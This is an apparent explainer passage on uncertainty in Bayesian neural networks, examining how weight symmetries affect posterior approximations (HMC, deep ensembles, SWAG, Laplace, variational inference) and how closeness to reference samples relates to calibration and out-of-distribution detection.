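| Dropout | 5.7 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Variational inference | 8.4 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| SWAG | 6.0 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Laplace | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Deep ensemble | – | – | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Multi-mode methods are also closer to HMC than single-mode methods are, at distances of 2.3 to 3.6 against 4.9 to 6.7, so the main finding doesn't depend on using an ensemble as the reference. This support is modest, because spreading samples over ten networks brings them nearer to almost any spread-out reference. The ranking among multi-mode methods does depend on the reference, since Laplace is the closest to the ensemble but the furthest from HMC.

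The deep ensemble comes closest to HMC, but its distance of 2.3 is still nearly half that of a single-mode Laplace approximation. Some of this distance may come from differences in training data between the two sets of networks rather than from the sampling methods.

The priors match. Izmailov and colleagues used a Gaussian with variance 1/5, and Laurent and colleagues' weight decay of 0.0001, multiplied by 50,000 training images, implies the same value. But the HMC chains used 40,960 of the 50,000 images and no data augmentation, whereas Laurent and colleagues shifted each photograph at random by up to four pixels and mirrored half of them. Each photograph therefore has 162 possible versions. The likelihood depends on the number of observations, and it is unclear whether the training set now has 50,000 of them or eight million, most of them near-duplicates. *On permutation symmetries in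 Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) leaves augmentation out of its experiments because it has no proper Bayesian interpretation in the likelihood. The same ambiguity affects the study's main references, whose networks were also trained on randomly shifted images.

Augmentation probably also explains much of the difference in accuracy. The deep ensemble classified 94.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 90.3% for HMC, and Laurent and colleagues count this in the ensemble's favour. Izmailov and colleagues, however, found in their own experiments that HMC did significantly better than deep ensembles.

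### Does HMC fail the symmetry test?

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi's other argument against HMC is based on the rule that interchangeable units have identical marginals. If no channel in a layer is special, all channels should contain the layer's largest weight equally often. They took 750 networks from each source and recorded which of the 16 channels in the first hidden convolutional layer held the largest weight, after averaging each 3 × 3 kernel into one number. Each channel should come up about 47 times per source.

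A chi-squared test adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The p-value is the probability that independent draws would give a total at least as large. For the ensemble it was 94.1%, so the counts looked uniform. For HMC it was around 10⁻³⁰⁰. In the last layer, which has 64 possible positions, the p-value was again near 10⁻³⁰⁰ for HMC, and it was only 2.3% for the ensemble, below the usual 5% threshold. That is weak evidence against the ensemble, because at least one of two tests would give a p-value that low by chance about one time in twenty.

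HMC's result is weaker evidence against uniformity than it appears, because the test assumes 750 independent draws, and each HMC sample starts where the previous one ended. If channel 7 holds the largest weight at the start of a chain, it may well still hold the largest weight at the end. In the extreme case, each of the three chains would keep its largest weight in a different channel throughout, giving three counts of 250 and thirteen of zero. The test would then reject uniformity overwhelmingly, even though the 750 samples were in effect only three independent draws.

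A chain that never leaves one ordering can predict as well as one that visits them all, since the reordered copies add nothing to the prediction. Laurent and colleagues concede that this could count in HMC's favour, as it wastes no samples on copies. Kobialka and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, likewise argue that samplers that stay in one region are not inherently at a disadvantage. The ensemble gets its uniform counts from random initialisation, so untrained networks would pass the same test.

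Comparing the predictions of different chains is a better check. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), HMC chains for the same kind of ResNet-20 agreed on 90% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on fewer than 60% in some sets of corrupted images. Their accuracy differed by up to 8% on certain corruptions, much more than it varied within a chain. Resampled versions of the chains agreed on more than 94% of images in every set, so the small number of samples alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The chains had therefore not fully converged, and the effect is largest on unfamiliar images, which uncertainty estimates are meant to handle. This is a stronger objection to using HMC as a reference than the channel counts.

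### Tests that need no reference

One can also check an approximation against the rules of Bayesian updating, with no stand-in for the posterior. If the data arrive in two batches, D₁ and D₂, then

p(ω | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | ω) p(ω | D₁)

The posterior after the first batch serves as the prior for the second, and the result must match the posterior from training on both batches together. Predictions must also be coherent. For instance, today's prediction should equal the average of the predictions one would make after seeing the next label, weighted by the probability one assigns to each label today.

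In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested common approximations in this way on synthetic regression problems and real image classification. Variational inference, Laplace, SWAG and stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics all failed, updating inconsistently, forgetting old data when new data arrived, and violating predictive coherence.

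Laurent and colleagues ranked much the same methods, so the approximation with the lowest MMD, though closest to a set of trained networks, may still not behave as a posterior should. Pituk and colleagues advise particular care in active, continual and transfer learning, where a model has to build on what it learned before. Their results matter less for the image tasks in the symmetry study, where a classifier is trained once and never has to update.

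### The released networks

Whatever their standing as a posterior sample, the trained networks are useful data in themselves, and the authors released them as a dataset called Checkpoints. The paper lists the following contents:

| Networks | Task | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons with 15 hidden units | Energy efficiency of buildings | 100,000 |
| Small LSTMs (recurrent networks) | Exchange rates | 10,000 |
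| OptuNet | MNIST | 10,000 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,048 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 9,216 |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 2,048 |

As of December 2025, TorchUncertainty's *Checkpoints* took up 300 GB on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which fits the paper's list. TorchUncertainty says the networks are in float16, which uses two bytes per weight, so a ResNet-18 needs about 22 MB and the 13,312 on the list would need just under 300 GB. The smaller networks take up too little space to tell from the total whether they are all there. TorchUncertainty's upload history records 8,200 MNIST networks in June 2024, compared with the 10,000 in the paper.

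Most of the files are archives of 1,024 networks each. They are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. TorchUncertainty has loading scripts for the two CIFAR-10 sets and for TinyImageNet, but not for the CIFAR-100 networks, which make up most of the collection.

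## What do the results imply for uncertainty estimates?

A small distance from the reference networks is useful only if the predictions are reliable. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi therefore also scored every method on how well its confidence matched its accuracy and how well it detected images unlike the training data.

### The measures

A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions.

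To detect unfamiliar images, the study relies mainly on mutual information, the measure of disagreement from the cats-and-dogs example. For M networks it is

MI = H((1/M) Σ pₘ) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

where pₘ is the list of class probabilities from network m and H is entropy. Images whose mutual information is above a chosen threshold count as unfamiliar. Precision is the share of these flagged images that really are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of all unfamiliar images that the threshold catches.

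AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall, so higher is better. FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so lower is better. A method can score well on one and badly on the other. On MNIST, dropout around one network had an excellent AUPR of 96.4% but a very poor FPR95 of 98.6%. Most pictures of clothing were rated less familiar than the digits, but more than one in twenty were rated more familiar than nearly all of them.

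### Where ten networks help

The study allows eleven comparisons between a method built around one network and the same method built around ten. Using ten networks improved accuracy and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) in all eleven comparisons, AUPR in ten, FPR95 in nine, and calibration in only five. The table shows the expected calibration errors (in per cent, one mode → ten modes).

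| Method | MNIST, OptuNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 26.1 → 36.8 | 14.7 → 4.3 | 16.4 → 9.9 |
| Variational inference | 7.4 → 17.5 | 24.6 → 2.8 | not available |
| SWAG | 4.9 → 17.5 | 2.3 → 1.5 | 10.5 → 3.6 |
| Laplace | 4.8 → 15.8 | 0.9 → 6.9 | 6.0 → 10.9 |

Averaging the networks' predictions usually lowers confidence, because the networks don't all favour the same class, and it usually raises accuracy. Large networks tend to be overconfident, so both changes bring confidence and accuracy closer together. OptuNet is so small that its predictions are already underconfident, so the same changes widen the gap. With variational inference, using ten networks instead of one raised accuracy from 78.1% to 86.5% and, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures, lowered average confidence by only about two points. Most of the extra calibration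 error therefore comes from the rise in accuracy.

The authors suspect a similar cause for Laplace on the ResNets. They think the method tunes each network's calibration after training, so averaging ten tuned networks makes the result underconfident. The harm to calibration on CIFAR-100 also depends on the measure. Adaptive calibration error, which uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, fell from 0.9 to 0.8 per mille. If the authors' explanation is right, the remedy is to tune the averaged prediction instead of each network.

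### Does a closer approximation detect unfamiliar images better?

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi expected better posterior estimation to go with better estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and in the main text they report a "strong connection" between the two. They are more doubtful in the appendix, where they call the correlations "not completely satisfying" and try the Wasserstein distance as an alternative, with no more success. In the slides for their conference talk, *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian DNN Posteriors* (2024), they wrote "No clear correlation".

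The TinyImageNet results support the slides. The table shows the methods with ten modes, ordered by distance from the reference.

| Method | Distance (‰) | AUPR (%) | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy (%) | MI, TinyImageNet | MI, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.0 | 86.3 | 50.2 | 70.3 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Laplace | 0.5 | 48.4 | 72.5 | 37.0 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Dropout | 4.3 | 74.8 | 58.2 | 70.2 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
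| SWAG | 6.7 | 96.5 | 55.9 | 69.3 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Laplace is the closest to the posterior but by far the worst detector, while SWAG is the furthest away and has the highest AUPR. The last two columns suggest why. Laplace's samples disagree a great deal about the textures, but almost as much about ordinary test images, so their disagreement hardly separates the two. SWAG's samples disagree much less overall, but nearly twice as much about the textures as about the test images. Laplace's Gaussian for the last layer was probably far too wide, which barely affects the measured distance because that layer contains so few of the weights.

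That flaw in the distance can't explain the MNIST results, where Laplace covered all of OptuNet's weights. Among the six single-mode methods, Laplace again came closest to the reference and had the lowest AUPR, 48.2%. The test used equal numbers of digits and clothing pictures, so random guessing would score about 50%.

A rank correlation compares the ranking of all the methods by closeness to the reference with their ranking by detection performance. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The values below are calculated from the published results and don't appear in the study.

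| Task | Number of methods | Closeness and AUPR | Closeness and FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-100, closeness has a rank correlation of 0.71 with FPR95, but plain accuracy does just as well, at 0.73. Variational inference had the worst FPR95, but it also had the worst accuracy, which alone would lead us to expect poor detection. On MNIST, much of the correlation between closeness and AUPR comes from the gap between methods with one mode and methods with ten. Within the six single-mode methods, the correlation is −0.26. The rows also aren't independent, since the same method appears with one mode and with ten.

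Using more than one network clearly helps, but not in every case. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi write that multi-mode methods, especially SWAG and deep ensembles, consistently detect unfamiliar images better than the others. On CIFAR-100, however, the Laplace approximation around a single network had an FPR95 of 42.4%, better than the deep ensemble's 45.6% and multi-mode SWAG's 50.6%.

With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference, being closer to the reference samples still didn't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar images. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, multi-mode Laplace was the furthest from the HMC samples of all the multi-mode methods, yet its AUPR of 90.5% was slightly above HMC's 90.0%. Predictions from the HMC samples disagreed most on unfamiliar images, with a mutual information of 0.91 against the deep ensemble's 0.67. They also disagreed more on familiar images, 0.30 against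 0.13, and the ensemble did better on both detection measures.

The results rule out using the distance to choose a method for detecting unfamiliar images. They don't show that the true posterior would give poor uncertainty estimates, because the distance compares weights, layer by layer, with those of networks that may be a poor sample of the posterior.

### Do ensembles train the same network twice?

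If the members of an ensemble all compute nearly the same function, they disagree little, even if their weights look entirely different. Laurent and colleagues call this functional collapse. To look for it, they took the 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, which form almost half a million pairs, and averaged each pair's mutual information over the test images. This average would be zero for two networks that compute the same function.

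On CIFAR-100, the disagreement scores for pairs of networks were all between about 0.10 and 0.12, so any two networks disagreed about as much as any other two. On the SVHN house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, the scores ranged from roughly 0.15 to 0.35. A pair's two scores were not significantly correlated. For TinyImageNet, with textures as the unfamiliar images, the correlation was significant but only 0.06. Picking ensemble members because they disagree on ordinary test images is therefore unlikely to improve detection of unfamiliar ones.

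The results for OptuNet were less reassuring. Its pairs scored from about 0.04 to 0.16 on the digits, and a fair number had less than half the typical disagreement. Pairs that agreed closely on digits also tended to agree on clothing. The authors conclude that small networks run a high risk of functional collapse, which they attribute to a simpler posterior. Even the lowest scores were above zero, though, so the networks lost some variety but were not exact duplicates.

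Reordering doesn't make duplicates likelier when the training runs are independent. Suppose training can reach only two functions, each with probability one half. Two runs then reach the same function half the time. Each function has a vast number of reordered copies, but each copy has a correspondingly smaller share of the probability, and the total for each function is still one half. In general, the chance of a duplicate is

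P(same function) = Σ p(f)²

where p(f) is the total probability of all copies of function f. Reordering multiplies the copies of every function alike, so it cancels out.

The pairwise experiment therefore provides evidence about how many different functions training can reach, but little about symmetry. For a ResNet-18 that number is evidently large, which weakens the case for adding a force that pushes ensemble members apart, at least as a guard against duplicates. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) likewise found several distinct modes in the predictions themselves, which reordering alone could not produce.

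### Do units change places during training?

Copies would be a problem for SWAG if two units swapped roles between snapshots, because SWAG would then average the weights of different units. To check for such swaps, Laurent and colleagues sorted each layer's units by their largest weight at successive training steps and compared the orders using Kendall's τ. This is the share of unit pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it, so an unchanged order scores 1.

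OptuNet's order rarely changed, except around a few points of instability. ResNet-18's order changed a lot while the learning rate was high and settled after the rate was cut at epochs 25 and 50. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi saw no sign of reordering late in training for either network, and take this as support for weight averaging.

The support is weaker than it looks, because SWAG collects its snapshots at a high learning rate, and ResNet-18's sorted order kept changing under that condition. But a change in the sorted order doesn't prove that units swapped roles. If two units have largest weights of 0.50 and 0.51, a little noise can reverse their ranking while both keep their roles. SWAG's accuracy is better evidence of whether units swapped. Its samples around one CIFAR-100 network classified 70.9% of images correctly, which would hardly be possible if the snapshots had their units in different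 orders.

### Where symmetries do cause trouble

Problems are more likely when a method combines weights from different copies, or tries to cover several copies with one simple shape. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) studied the second case in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*. They used variational inference to fit a single Gaussian to two equal peaks, and it settled halfway between them when the peaks were up to about five standard deviations apart. It settled on one peak only when the peaks were farther apart. In the usual textbook account, variational inference settles on one peak because its loss heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none.

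They then used a network with two trainable weights, f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), and data from the function α|x|. The weights (α, −α) and (−α, α) both fit the data perfectly. The point halfway between them is (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. As expected, ordinary variational inference put its Gaussian between the two solutions.

Their remedy replaces the Gaussian with an average of its reordered copies. Sampling from this average gives the same functions as sampling from the Gaussian, so only training changes. The new objective adds a bonus that measures how easily one can tell which copy a sample came from. The bonus is zero for a Gaussian halfway between two copies and largest when the copies don't overlap, so it pushes the Gaussian towards a single peak. A few random reorderings are enough to estimate the bonus.

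The gains were small. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30 hidden units and hardly at all with five. In the two-weight example with α = 0.2, the mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.12, but the standard deviation across runs was larger than the difference. Gelberg and colleagues prove that copies lie relatively closer together in wider networks, so they expect the problem to grow with width. But the copies are close because some units are nearly alike, and a network halfway between two such copies computes nearly the same function as they do. The estimate of the bonus also becomes noisier as networks grow, which currently limits the method to small networks.

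Averaging the weights of separately trained networks is a more serious case. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* tests this by training pairs of networks with variational inference and interpolating linearly between their means and standard deviations. Predictions deteriorated badly along the way. The researchers then reordered the second network's units to match the first as closely as possible. Finding the best match for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so their algorithm improves the match one layer at a time. After matching, the deterioration disappeared for three-layer perceptrons on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and almost disappeared for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

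This is consistent with the pairwise experiment, because two matched networks and every network on the line between them can all fit the data well and still give different predictions for the same house number. A deep ensemble avoids the matching problem because it averages predictions, which don't depend on the order of the units.

Samplers can waste effort visiting weight settings that produce the same function. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* that a sampler needs to visit different functions but can ignore the copies of each, and that many short chains do this better than one long one. They tested networks with three hidden layers of 16 tanh units. Because tanh units allow sign flips as well as reorderings, each function in these networks has about 2.58 × 10⁵⁴ equivalent weight settings. Assuming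 three functional modes with probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, they derived an upper limit of 1,274 chains.

Wiese and colleagues took one sample from each of 1,274 chains and compared the result with 1,274 samples from a single chain. Their 2024 summary lists nine regression datasets. The many chains predicted much better on the yacht data and worse on the energy data, with mostly small differences or ties on the rest. The many chains also beat deep ensembles on all nine, but each ensemble had only ten members. The limit of 1,274 chains is very cautious, since under the same assumptions fewer than 60 would reach the rarest mode with 99% probability. The number of modes matters far more than the number of copies, but it is unknown in a real network.

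### Rescaling and the Laplace approximation

Rescaling can change an uncertainty estimate even when a method uses only one network. Users of the Laplace approximation often choose the width of the prior after training, by maximising an estimate of p(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that the width chosen this way depends on which rescaled copy of the network came out of training.

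For a single ReLU unit with plenty of data, their formula gives a prior precision (one over the variance) close to one over the sum of the squared weights. A unit with weights 3 and 1 therefore gets a precision of about 1/10, while its rescaled copy, with weights √3 and √3, gets about 1/6. The two units compute the same function but get different uncertainty estimates.

Pal and Rai took one classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST and randomly rescaled its units in 20 ways that left its output unchanged. Across these versions, the standard method's precisions differed by a factor of up to four, and the resulting class probabilities by up to 26 percentage points. To fix this, they convert the network to a standard copy before fitting the Gaussian, such as the one in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. All 20 versions then gave the same estimates, to within rounding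 error.

Their next experiment is more informative, because random rescaling is a harsher test than ordinary training and here they left the scales of three CIFAR-10 convolutional networks as training had set them. Standard Laplace gave an average confidence of 53% and an accuracy of 77%. Converting each network to its standard copy raised confidence to 64% and cut the calibration error from 24.8% to 13.0%, with almost no change in accuracy. Conversion did not improve last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-100 ResNets, because those networks were already close to their standard copies.

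The symmetry study also applied Laplace only to the last layer of its ResNets, so the poor results there probably have another cause. Weight imbalance is more likely to have affected Laplace on OptuNet, because the trained weights were far from balanced and Laplace covered the whole network.

Building networks without symmetries is a more direct test of how much symmetries matter. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) introduces two ways to modify standard architectures so that they have fewer symmetries. The loss stayed low along straight lines between separately trained networks of this kind, without matching their units first, and Bayesian training was faster and more effective. This suggests that symmetries hinder Bayesian training in practice, although the modified architectures may also be easier to train for other reasons.
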